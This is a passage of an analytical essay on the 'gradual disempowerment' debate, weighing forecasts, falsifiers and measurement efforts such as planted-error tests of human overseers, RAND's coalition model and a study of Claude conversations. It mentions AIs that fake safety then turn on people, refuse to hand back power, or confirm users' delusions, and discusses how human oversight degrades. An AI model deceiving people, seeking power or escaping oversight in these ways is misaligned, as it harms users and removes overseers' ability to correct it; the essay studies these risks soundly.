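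Davidson thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people would have time to understand the process and could use AI to help them resist it. An AI takeover or a coup, by contrast, might become apparent only when it was too late to respond.

A member of Forethought's team expressed similar doubts in the comments on the group's launch post, saying they were "less convinced that people wouldn't foresee" the bad scenarios and act, especially with advanced AI assistance. The more likely scenarios seemed to them more "alien" than clearly bad. The commenter said that opinions in the group varied and that Davidson was "pretty worried". They added that anyone who took the scenarios seriously should see more value in a single multinational AGI project, since it would weaken competition.

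Another commenter answered that many people were already failing to see the problem coming, including AI safety researchers who had trusted companies to put safety before competition. This commenter also argued that foresight wouldn't be enough, because in a social dilemma each person gains by contributing to the bad outcome even when everyone can see it coming.

Opinion polls could show whether people recognise that they are losing influence, but only their later decisions could show whether they can reverse the loss. Mowshowitz made the same point about the paper's proposed indicators when he asked what anyone would do after measuring a problem. Davidson's truthful advisers might not help either, since, as one commenter observed, political leaders regularly appoint or listen to bad advisers even when better ones are available.

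The authors didn't claim that their problem should come before all others. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked how work should be divided between gradual disempowerment and the danger of AI that turns on people after pretending to be safe. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, replied that work on deceptive AI was still underfunded and that research on gradual disempowerment was much less ready to begin. He also suggested that gradual disempowerment might be part of the alignment problem or an extension of it, because AIs loyal to a person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem for them. Davidson expects something similar.

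### Expectations and dates

The table states what each side should expect to observe if its arguments are right.

| Crux | Proponents expect | Critics expect | The critics' date or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AIs own capital? | AIs accumulate wealth, or use their owners' wealth for their own ends | People own nearly all capital and receive the benefits | None; the 50% tax is an option |
| Will property rights hold? | Owners keep their titles but lose their say, or can't afford necessities | Courts protect people who do no paid work, and their income supports them | None |
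| Will human demand steer culture? | AI-made culture changes what people want, against their interests | People turn away from products that visibly harm their users | None |
| Is partial misalignment stable? | Deployed AIs stay somewhat misaligned for years | AI research soon fixes the faults, or the AIs prove to be seeking power | "Years", with no number |
| Is competition stronger than self-interest? | Leaders keep giving up control so as not to fall behind | Leaders agree on limits before they lose power themselves | None |
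| Will people notice in time? | Warnings come too late, or people see them and can't act together | People recognise the loss and reverse it | None |

None of the critics gave a date by which their expectations should come true, and neither did "Gradual Disempowerment", so both sides can say that a failed prediction needs more time.

In these early exchanges, only people who took the danger seriously gave dates. Mowshowitz warned that "gradual" might mean only a few years. He quoted the researcher known as Davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within 1 to 5 years (2026 to 2030, counted from early 2025) and human extinction within 10 to 20 (2035 to 2045). Mowshowitz found the timing plausible. He also thought the irrecoverable loss might already have happened when DeepSeek released its r1 model. Nobody could have observed that loss, or could observe the point at which extinction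 becomes inevitable in Critch's forecast.

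## Requests for tests and the authors' answers, 2025 to 2026

Raymond Douglas, one of the 2025 paper's authors, published *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* on 29 May 2025, four months after the paper appeared. In it, he asked other researchers to help with the parts the paper's critics had found missing. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours, and he promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans sent to him. He later noted that he had received seven.

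### Douglas's open questions

Douglas listed the counterarguments he had met most often:

- People can copy whatever strategy AIs use to gain wealth and power, much as a small investor shares in the market's growth by buying an index fund.
- People can use aligned AI to solve the problem.
- Humanity will have its own incentives to solve it, so extra effort should go to other existential risks.
- Technology will favour defence over attack, or citizens who organise over governments that oppress them.
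- Total prosperity will grow faster than people's share of it shrinks.
- The remedy is mostly more democracy, and possibly less capitalism or a better kind.

He wanted someone to build the best version of each argument and work out what extra assumptions it needs. He didn't say which of the arguments would change his mind if it held up.

The argument about prosperity depends on how fast the economy grows and how fast people's share of it shrinks. Suppose the economy grows by 10 per cent a year while people's share shrinks each year by 5 per cent of its current value. Their income then rises by 4.5 per cent a year. After fifty years they are about nine times richer, with less than a twelfth of their original share. If the share shrank by 12 per cent a year instead, their income would fall from the start. The argument is therefore a good reply to claims of absolute disempowerment if the share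 shrinks slowly enough, but it does not answer claims of relative disempowerment.

Douglas also thought that some readers had taken the paper to be mainly about competition. He wrote that society already contains patterns that gain influence without anyone planning it, and that technology can make people self-destructive even when no rival benefits, as certain drugs do. Much of the dispute with Davidson was about whether leaders could agree to stop racing, but Douglas held that such an agreement would remove only part of the danger. He suggested imagining a powerful world government that could regulate competition, and asking which parts of the problem it would solve. Until someone answers that question, the end of the AI race wouldn't count as a falsifier.

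Some critics expect property rights to hold in a way that lets people keep their influence. Douglas wrote, "Personally, I expect they won't by default." This is one of the few direct predictions in his post. It has no date, and "by default" makes it hard to falsify, because if property rights survived, he could credit the people who worked to protect them. He complained that most existing models assume such rights, and he wanted research on when they had failed in the past and on what it would mean for AIs to hold them. To his credit, his list of historical cases to study includes Norway, a difficult case for the comparison with oil states that he defends.

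On indicators, Douglas asked which features of the world are relevant, how to approximate and forecast them, and how to choose a representative set. He also asked how to allow for important things that nobody can measure, and how to present the results to governments that may have their own reasons to reduce people's influence. Another worry was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become useless once people aim at it. For example, if a law required a person to make half of all corporate decisions, firms could comply by hiring people to click "approve".

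Douglas called this "the project I most wish I could personally do" and added that he was making no effort to do it. He said more ideas for indicators would be welcome, but he gave no thresholds for the eleven the paper had already named.

He expected red tape against gradual disempowerment to be "basically doomed in the long term" and "pretty crucial in the short term". He didn't say where the short term ends, so the prediction is hard to score. For example, a law requiring doctors to sign every prescription would count as helping in the short term if it were still in force in 2035, and as doomed in the long term if parliament repealed it in 2036.

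Douglas asked in passing how the world would have to look in three years for people to feel that things were going to go well. This may be the most useful question in the post, but he left it open. An answer in May 2025 would have provided a test for May 2028, specifically a test of good news, where the paper's forecasts are weakest.

### A reader without a coherent model

Douglas proposed building AI that complements people's work, along with tests that reward developers for doing so. A commenter asked why this would help, since full automation would soon follow anyway. The commenter added that they could not hold in mind a coherent model of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims, but said they might be missing something.

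Douglas conceded that his proposal could make the problem worse in some ways, but guessed that it was necessary for a solution and planned to write up his reasons. The commenter also doubted that complementary tools would delay full automation, and Douglas said the commenter could well be right. He attributed their other differences to deeper assumptions, saying that he probably gave more weight to AI's effects on society and thought the eventual form of advanced AI was easier to influence. He offered to discuss where their models differed if it seemed important, but didn't describe his own.

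A reader who can't reconstruct an argument can't work out what would refute it. One reader's difficulty is weak evidence that the argument is incoherent, but this reader thought often about risks from AI. A short list of the claim's assumptions would have helped more than the promise of a later conversation.

Another commenter gave a reason to expect full automation, arguing that automating 90 per cent of tasks captures almost none of the value because a long tail of difficult cases remains. If so, firms should gain little from AI until they can remove people altogether, and then gain a great deal. In the earlier example based on Korinek and Suh's model, however, output quadruples by the time machines can do 60 per cent of tasks. Economists should be able to tell from company accounts, well before full automation, which pattern is closer to the truth.

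### The control people have now

Douglas, Duvenaud, Krueger and Kulveit also mentored a project on how a gradual loss of influence could become permanent. In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025) assumed that researchers know how to build AI that shuts down when asked, and described eight ways people could still lose their influence permanently. In one, the law gives AI systems a right not to be switched off. In another, people still have the off switch, but organisations that ever use it lose to those that never do.

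These routes are easier to observe than a general loss of influence. Anyone can see whether a parliament has passed such a law. Counting how often firms switch off their AI would be less informative, because a firm with reliable AI has little reason to do it. A better test would be whether firms that shut down a faulty system lose customers to competitors that kept theirs running.

GideonF defined permanent disempowerment as the loss of any meaningful influence over the state and direction of civilisation. The loss wouldn't be permanent, however long it lasted, if people could still agree to switch the AI systems off. One commenter asked which civilisation the definition refers to. A human society could govern itself and own plenty of resources inside a much larger civilisation of AIs, and it is unclear whether its members would count as disempowered.

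David Manheim raised a more basic objection under the same post. He wrote that disempowerment implies losing control that people have now, and that the argument leaves that control poorly defined. If control means that a majority of citizens can get what they want, they have already lost it. A majority in a liberal democracy can't reliably make a particular company turn off a data centre, and even a much larger majority couldn't do so quickly. Critics could therefore reasonably say that the loss of control isn't new, and that AI isn't obviously accelerating it except by concentrating wealth and power.

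David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, replied that AI had made a difference over the last couple of years. He thought the objection was also wrong about earlier history if one included other technologies that model people and help turn money into influence. Manheim answered that even this trend was a couple of decades old at most, and held only in some circumstances in the West. Krueger roughly agreed. He suggested algorithmic trading and marketing as older examples, but called the judgement subjective and uncertain.

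Another commenter thought that a large majority that cared enough could usually get its way by passing a law. When it couldn't, the commenter thought this was because some people had more power than others, which is different from humanity losing power. Manheim replied that most people had still lost control, and that power held so unevenly could soon pass to AI.

Krueger said he tended to see gradual disempowerment as a continuation of historical trends, whereas his co-author Duvenaud would stress that things change once people become redundant. The two views need different tests. If Krueger is right, people should already be losing influence, and researchers could look for a decline in the past twenty years of data, for example in how closely policy follows the wishes of poor voters. Finding no decline would count against his view but hardly against the one he attributes to Duvenaud, because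 employers and governments still needed people throughout those years.

### Duvenaud's numbers

David Duvenaud committed himself further in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded on 21 August 2025. The organisation released it on 27 January 2026 as *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy*. Its announcement states that, according to the paper, AI able to do all human work "inevitably leads" to gradual disempowerment. The paper itself says "could", so a critic who disproved inevitability would have refuted the advertisement. Forethought put the same matter as a question in the title of its September 2025 interview with Douglas, *Is Gradual Disempowerment Inevitable?*

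Duvenaud put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. By "doom" he meant that almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people are still alive. The 2025 paper gives no such deadline. His figure also covers sudden takeovers by AI, so it isn't a probability of gradual disempowerment alone.

Wiblin asked what the figure would be for someone who welcomed a future full of busy, intelligent beings that Duvenaud doesn't find beautiful. Duvenaud answered 5 or 10 per cent, mostly for the danger that one stable power takes over and gets its values wrong. At least 60 percentage points of his forecast therefore depend on values. Two observers in 2100 could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether he was right, unless he had specified his values in detail beforehand.

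He expects the average person to do well at first, possibly for a long time, as goods and services become cheaper and better. The frightening phase comes when the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource runs short, perhaps land or energy, though he has no strong opinion on which. He spoke of an economy hundreds or thousands of times as large as today's. A thousandfold increase would take about 26 years at 30 per cent annual growth and about 234 years at 3 per cent. His forecast therefore fits a crisis in the 2050s or the 2250s, and prosperity before then wouldn't count against it. He thinks people might lose political power sooner.

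Some of the signs Duvenaud described in the interview should appear earlier. The observations in the last column of the table follow from his wording, but he didn't supply them himself.

| What Duvenaud expects | The condition he gives | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It comes to seem irresponsible to put people in charge of anything important, such as surgery | Machines do the work better | Patients and insurers go on preferring human surgeons long after machines get better results |
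| Employers don't hire people even at very low wages, because managing them is too much trouble | Machines are cheaper and more reliable | Highly automated firms keep hiring people at low wages |
| Politicians promise to keep people involved, but the policies are ineffective or never happen | Governments face strong competitive pressure | A country enforces such a policy for ten years and keeps up with its rivals |
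| Governments restrict protest and civil disobedience | Perhaps 30 or 40 per cent of people have a great deal of free time | Countries that pass this level keep today's freedoms |
| Governments have fully obedient AI, while everyone else gets restricted versions | Citizens could use AI to organise against the government | Citizens' AI still helps them organise lawful opposition |
| A coup or another fast loss of control | Much of the military is automated, or people have weaker ties to the state | Automated armed forces stay under elected control for decades |

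The forecast about protest comes closest to having a threshold. Duvenaud said a state would collapse if it let that many idle people protest as effectively as they can today. In the early 2020s more than 30 per cent of South Africa's labour force was unemployed, and the country remained a democracy. This is weak evidence against his forecast, because South Africa still depended on the people who had jobs, and its unemployed citizens had no AI to help them organise.

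Researchers could already start testing Duvenaud's forecast about restricted AI by asking AI products sold in different countries, each year, for help organising a lawful protest against the government. If the products became less helpful, especially in democracies, that would support the forecast.

A coup would be hard to classify. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the most likely future begins with some gradual disempowerment, which he thinks is already happening in a few small ways, and ends with a faster loss of control. If a general used automated forces to overthrow a government, Duvenaud could say that gradual disempowerment had helped make it possible, while Davidson could say that it was the concentration of power among humans he had expected.

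### Duvenaud's doubts

Duvenaud said he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep some small share of the machine economy's income forever, and he called this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument. He also partly withdrew his claim that people living on a universal basic income would treat politics as a zero-sum contest, in which one group's gain is another's loss. He conceded that they might instead persuade the government to raise the payment for everyone.

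His main example of owners losing out was the English aristocracy, which held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he understood, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. Barnett had used the same example on the EA Forum to argue that they didn't necessarily become poorer. Economic historians could settle this from estate records, without waiting for AI. If the aristocrats kept their wealth in absolute terms, the example would support only relative disempowerment.

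Duvenaud thinks the biggest reason for hope is that people will have aligned AI to warn and advise them. He said this may not be enough, because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as happened before the First World War, and because governments may not allow citizens to have AI that is truly loyal to them. He said one of the paper's central claims is that nobody can tell whether better coordination or harmful incentives will dominate in the long run. Neither outcome would falsify this claim, which is much weaker than his personal estimate of 70 to 80 per cent.

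Duvenaud agreed with Wiblin that the whole set of ideas seemed to be at an early, "beta" stage. He said he had come on the podcast partly to offer an amateur analysis that would provoke historians, economists and sociologists into producing a better one. He called claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" very vague. To test them, researchers would have to define what it means for a group to want something and work out what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. He also said his co-author Deger Turan, who runs Metaculus, was helping to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index.

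Duvenaud was also working on a way to test long-range forecasts. He and several others, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, were trying to train a language model only on text written before about 1930. They would ask it how likely newspaper headlines from 1940 were, and improve the method until the model did well. They could then apply the same method to a model trained on text up to 2025 and ask it about headlines from 2035. With headlines, nobody has to decide in advance which statistic will matter.

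This would give the debate a forecasting method with a record of successes and failures, which it now lacks. But the whole record would come from a world that needed human labour. A method that predicts 1940 well from 1930 might fail in 2035 if AI had changed the relationship between states and citizens. Krueger attributes to Duvenaud the view that this relationship will change, so good results on the past should reassure Krueger more than Duvenaud.

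### A standard from another dispute

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu explained what evidence they require for a prediction of catastrophe. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the question. They were criticising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligent AI. They didn't discuss gradual disempowerment, but their standard can be applied to it.

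Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that has evidence behind it and makes testable predictions about AI systems that precede superintelligence. They think it would be unreasonable to ask for direct evidence of the catastrophe, but they call a theory that predicts only what future superintelligent AI will do "functionally unfalsifiable". They also want evidence that fits the theory better than its rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares had presented cases of chatbots blackmailing and flattering people as signs of alien motives, and Barnett and colleagues replied that humans do these things too. They give little credit to a theory that explains events only after the fact.

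Gradual disempowerment meets the requirement about earlier systems fairly well. Its equivalent of an earlier AI model is a state or firm that already depends less on people, and the 2025 paper makes predictions about such cases, as in its comparison with oil states. It is less successful at making predictions that differ from those of rival accounts. Weaker unions could explain a falling labour share as well as AI could, and Davidson expects much the same losses for ordinary citizens. How well the theory does also depends on the version. Krueger's version predicts effects that researchers can look for now, while a version in which everything changes once people become redundant predicts much less before then.

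### Jedlička's alternative

In August 2026 Jedlička asked the proponents to explain how people would fight back. He didn't deny that AI could erode people's influence.

Jedlička expects AI to divide people. Those whose income depends on the AI industry could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and those who know AI mainly through lost jobs and autonomy could form a movement against them. He sees early signs of this conflict in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and screenwriters' 2023 demands for rules on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, and he thinks they may be better at organising than the workers earlier machines replaced.

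Jedlička calls the possible turning point the "social singularity". It is the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect how companies develop and use it or how governments control it. This could happen before the technology arrives, and might prevent it from arriving. Jedlička would need to say how much redirection counts before anyone could score a forecast of the social singularity. Redirection could range from a contract that limits AI in screenwriting, which has already changed its use in one industry, to a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI.

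He admits that the timing and character of such upheavals are hard to predict, since revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them. He leaves it to later research to specify when each of his social mechanisms becomes decisive. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for an extended period before unrest breaks out seemingly from nowhere, so thirty years of declining influence without unrest would not contradict him.

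Some of his mechanisms could also lead to opposite reactions. In a study he cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. He expects such bonds to make some people defend AI, and he expects others to rebel against machines that seem to limit their freedom. Without an estimate of how many people will do each, any mix of loyalty and rebellion would fit his predictions.

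Jedlička's historical examples support his argument less than they first seem to. The Luddites attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. These cases show that disruptive technology provokes organised resistance, but Jedlička notes that their direct impact was often short-lived, and the machines spread anyway. A proponent of gradual disempowerment could cite the same riots. Jedlička also stresses that early choices can become hard to reverse, as with the railway gauge that Britain's Parliament settled in 1846. If early choices about AI lead it to replace people, the difficulty of reversing those choices would help explain why people's loss of influence might last.

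In his interview a year earlier, Duvenaud had already described unemployed citizens becoming full-time activists, and governments taking away their freedoms because the activism is so effective. Mass protest alone would therefore not favour Jedlička over Duvenaud. Governments' responses would be more informative. Researchers could list the countries where, say, at least 1 per cent of the population had joined protests against AI, and record whether the government had restricted AI or the protesters three years later. Jedlička accepts that governments may suppress some movements, so he would have to say how often he expects movements to succeed.

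Jedlička's most easily tested claim is that he expects the United States, the European Union and China to go on adopting AI in different ways and at different speeds, because their institutions differ. He thinks the EU's social insurance and workers' rights may help it cope with job losses. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist replacing people to be displaced eventually by those who don't, which implies that the regional differences should shrink. Neither side has proposed a date for testing this, but if European countries kept strong protections for human work until 2040, for example, without falling behind America and China, the evidence would favour Jedlička. If they abandoned the protections in order to catch up, it would favour Kulveit and colleagues.

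### Restatements in late 2026

By late 2026 the claim had reached a general audience. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explained it with an imaginary hammer company. The owner doesn't want to lay off her workers, but a competitor buys robots that make cheaper hammers, so she has to do the same or close.

Kulveit told CBS News that states that don't need their citizens are "less likely to be democratic". This new wording is slightly easier to test than the ICML summary's prediction of a weaker incentive, because political scientists rate how democratic countries are every year, while nobody can directly observe an incentive. The new wording still has no date or threshold.

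The prediction is about likelihood, so one country can't test it well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 per cent of democracies would survive the next twenty years in any case, but that Kulveit expected only 50 per cent of those that no longer needed their citizens to survive. If one such democracy failed, the likelihood ratio in favour of his view would be 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If five out of ten failed, and the outcomes were independent, it would be about 9. Neighbouring democracies often fail together, so the true ratio would be lower.

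Kulveit also said that if people are just competing with machines, they "will probably lose". This commits him to a probability above one half that people would lose under that condition, which he thinks they can and should avoid.

The article recommends starting with indicators, including detailed figures on which jobs AI can do and how many workers it displaces. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, added that measurement isn't enough without action. She argued that people who let AI do their work lose the skill to do it, and then can't step in when something goes wrong. She would keep people involved at fixed steps, even if that slows the work. Her claim about skills is much quicker to test than most claims in this debate. Researchers could have one group of accountants approve an AI's work for a year while another group does the work itself, then have both prepare the same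 accounts unaided.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, made a similar argument in a Harvard lecture on 22 October. The Harvard Salient criticised the lecture in *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*. Ball published a version in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. OpenAI also published it as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views are his own.

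Ball imagines a company where AI does almost everything and human involvement only causes delay. If companies throughout the world economy became like this, he writes, competition would drive people to give up their primacy over commerce. He calls what happens next "anyone's guess" and says that people might benefit tremendously, a few might rule the rest, or everyone might lose influence together. Since he allows for all of these, no outcome could contradict his list.

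He does offer a clearer account of what people have to lose. He agrees with critics that no "we" controls the world, but argues that people collectively have primacy because no other species seriously competes with them for resources. This partly answers Manheim's objection. A majority of citizens may be unable to make a company turn off its data centre, but some person can still turn it off. If one day nobody could, people would have lost a power they have now.

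Ball rejects the idea that this loss is inevitable. According to The Harvard Salient, he favours agreements between government and industry, with incentives for companies to avoid building the most dangerous systems. But he believes that many people in the industry privately consider the loss inevitable or can't describe a plausible alternative, and he takes their near-silence as a sign of this. They might also be silent because few of them believe the loss is inevitable. An anonymous survey of AI companies' employees would be better evidence, and it could include a question about the year by which they expect the loss to happen.

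## Attempts to measure disempowerment, 2025 to 2026

Turan and others were working on the Gradual Disempowerment Index by August 2025. Over the next year, other people tried to measure disempowerment with tests of human overseers, a mathematical model of group decisions, and a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. So far, only the conversation study has produced measurements.

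### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

Duvenaud didn't name Turan's collaborators when he mentioned the index to 80,000 Hours. Wiblin, summarising the interview, said the index was meant to track how much agency people are losing over time. Almost a year later, there seemed to be no public version. In early July 2026, Turan's forecasting site, Metaculus, listed three indexes: one on the spread of AI, one on readiness for AGI in 2030, and one on threats to American democracy.

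Turan's group might follow the model of Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*. Political scientists from the watchdog group Bright Line Watch chose its 39 indicators in six areas, including electoral integrity and civil liberties. Forecasters answer questions about the indicators and compete for $10,000 in prizes. A similar index for disempowerment could provide questions with deadlines and agreed ways of settling the answers, which the eleven indicators in the 2025 paper lack.

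The overall level of such an index would measure what forecasters expect, so it could change just because they had read a persuasive article. A single average would also hide the links between societal systems. Suppose one country scores 90 out of 100 for people's influence over the state and 45 each for the economy and culture, while another scores 60 for all three. Both average 60, but citizens of the first country have a much better chance of using politics to regain influence over the economy and culture.

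The index would be most useful when read alongside Metaculus's AI Diffusion Index, which has 21 questions about how quickly society will integrate AI through 2030. If AI spread quickly and people's measured influence stayed level, that would count against Krueger's view that people are already losing influence. Turan and his colleagues don't appear to have said publicly what they expect the index to show.

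Two related projects don't fill the gap. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website, collects economic, cultural and social figures under the heading of gradual disempowerment, but its subtitle already describes AI's influence as "growing". Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose a measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI. It could help test Davidson's forecast that a few people will gain power at everyone else's expense, but it wouldn't show whether those few were losing control to AI.

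### Adoption and control

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that AI adoption figures are a poor substitute for measuring disempowerment directly. People who used AI to write all their code wouldn't necessarily be disempowered, and many would welcome the help. The author thinks it is hard to find any adoption figure that clearly tracks disempowerment, and suggests also interviewing people who use AI in each industry.

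The author also suggests borrowing formal definitions of power from AI research. One of these, POWER, is roughly how well an agent could achieve a goal from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. An agent with more options usually scores higher. The author warns that this can mislead, because someone with a remote control for the universe isn't very powerful if they don't know what the buttons do.

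Suppose a remote control has 100 buttons, each of which grants a different wish, and its owner may press one. POWER is calculated for an agent that makes the best possible choice, so the owner would score 1 for every wish. An owner who doesn't know which button grants which wish has to guess, with a 1 in 100 chance of success and a score of 0.01. Citizens with a legal right to overrule an AI they don't understand are in a similar position. A researcher who measured their power by listing their rights would greatly overestimate it.

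Measuring predictability would capture part of what POWER misses. The author considers people more disempowered the less they can predict how a system will behave. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more control than one who keeps prompting an AI and picks the best result. A commenter adds that a piano empowers a composer more than software that can produce any sound wave, although the software can do more. The commenter also expects designers to start building interfaces for AIs instead of people, a shift researchers could track. But someone can predict a system without controlling it, like a commuter who knows the train timetable by heart but has no say in it.

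The simplest proposed measure is to ask people whether they feel disempowered. One commenter cites the film *The Matrix*, in which machines control everything around the characters. The characters would report no loss of influence because they believe they are living ordinary lives in the late 1990s. People in a comfortable state of relative disempowerment might not notice a loss either, so reassuring survey answers would be weak evidence against the 2025 paper's claim.

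### Planted errors

The post's most practical proposal is a test of whether overseers rubber-stamp an AI's recommendations. An examiner sends an overseer some recommendations that should be rejected and counts how many the overseer approves.

For example, suppose an AI recommends decisions on 10,000 real claims a month in each of two benefits offices, and officials in each office reject 100 of its recommendations. The low rejection rate could mean the AI is nearly always right or hardly anyone is checking. The examiner adds 50 claims with serious errors. The calculation below assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that all 100 rejections were justified.

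| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Real recommendations rejected | 100 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50, or 90% | 3 of 50, or 6% |
| Estimated errors among the real claims | 100 / 0.90 = 111 | 100 / 0.06 = 1,667 |
| Real errors that officials approved | 11 | 1,567 |

Fifty planted errors are enough to show that the two offices' catch rates differ. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 79 to 96 per cent for Office A and 2 to 16 per cent for Office B. But fifty is too few to estimate precisely how many real errors Office B's officials approved. The number could be anywhere from about 520 to 4,750.

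The examiner would also need to test officials on drafts written by people, because officials were signing papers unread long before AI. If they catch 90 per cent of errors in drafts by junior colleagues but only 6 per cent in drafts by AI, the AI has probably made them less careful. If the two rates are equally low, the office has a supervision problem that AI didn't cause.

A commenter who has written about failures of oversight thinks that the test will catch many of them, but mainly the expected kinds that are easy to plant. The test also leaves out the institution's incentives. An organisation may refuse to act on a warning because it fears legal liability, or may act too slowly. Suppose Office A's officials flag 45 of the 50 planted errors (90 per cent), but their managers correct only 9 (18 per cent) before the payments go out. To measure how many errors the office corrects, an examiner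 would have to follow each warning until someone acted on it, and keep the managers unaware of the test.

High catch rates after years of heavy AI use would count against the idea that human oversight becomes a formality, if managers also acted on the warnings. The post doesn't propose a rate or a deadline, but an agency could set both before its first test.

### RAND's model of group decisions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the non-profit research organisation RAND, model the loss of influence in groups in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing on it, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions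 are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

AI can reduce human agency when people lose their places in a decision, when AIs gain places, or when AIs control the agenda by choosing which options people see. Boudreaux, in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls agenda control the subtlest of the three because people never learn about the options the AI left out.

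In a hypothetical committee of five that appoints staff by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition.

| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions with only people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people, after two lose their places | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three people and two AIs | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Five people, who choose from an AI's shortlist | 10 | 4 | 0 |

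The result in the last row depends on what the researcher counts. A researcher who looks only at the vote will find five people in full control, as in the first row. One who also includes the shortlisting will find that a successful coalition needs the AI as well as three people, because no candidate can get the job unless the AI shortlists them. The model can represent agenda control, but someone first has to discover that the AI is choosing the options.

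The main formal result is an end state in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux propose it as a reference point for monitoring how far human agency has eroded. Three generals who ruled a country together would also fit this description if they had to agree and nobody else had any power. This is the outcome Davidson fears, and it could happen without AI. To test for gradual disempowerment, a researcher would have to combine the result with the measure of who belongs to the coalition.

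The result also doesn't explain why people couldn't leave the end state. Boudreaux gave RAND three reasons: the AIs might refuse to hand back power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. Organisations could test the last two well before any end state. For example, a hospital could run its scheduling without AI for a week each year and record how long its staff took to restore normal service. Moon and Boudreaux recommend checking whether organisations could restore human decision-making. If organisations could still do this cheaply after ten years of relying on AI, there would be much less reason to expect an irreversible loss.

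Boudreaux suggests three warning signs to follow over time:

- How often people override an AI's recommendations. The rate may fall because people have stopped checking or because the AI has improved, and planted errors could show which.
- How much time people have to decide. An official who handles 60 claims in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, but only 30 seconds if the number rises to 960.
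- How much authority an AI has, and whether it handles one task or many. This is the easiest to establish from an organisation's own rules, although staff may follow its advice on matters outside its formal authority.

Moon and Boudreaux want governments to consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and military operations, but their recommendations don't include a figure. Boudreaux told RAND in June 2026 that he and his colleagues were developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decisions.

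He also said that people would eventually reach a threshold where AI had shaped all their options, but gave no date. It would count against this prediction if an audit in ten years found that people still proposed most of the options and regularly chose ones the AI had advised against. Neither the model's summary nor the interview includes such a falsifier.

### Claude's conversations with its users

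*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) made a narrower measurement, using about 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had also helped write the 2025 paper.

They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In one of their examples, a resident is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into valuing it less, or draft her a public comment that doesn't express her view.

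The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compared this to the position of a doctor, who has great influence over patients but may use it entirely in their interest. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

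| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe | A severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

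The drop from moderate to severe cases is steepest for actions, where moderate cases are about 53 times as common. Quite a few people let Claude make an important decision for them, but very few appear to let it run their lives. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of them ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. The researchers think both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say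 so.

Classification errors could push the figures the other way. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95 per cent of test cases, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level in every case except the severe ones. Small error rates can also distort estimates for rare categories. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 5,000 as severe, these errors would make up about a quarter of the apparent severe cases of distorted belief and could account for all those of distorted action.

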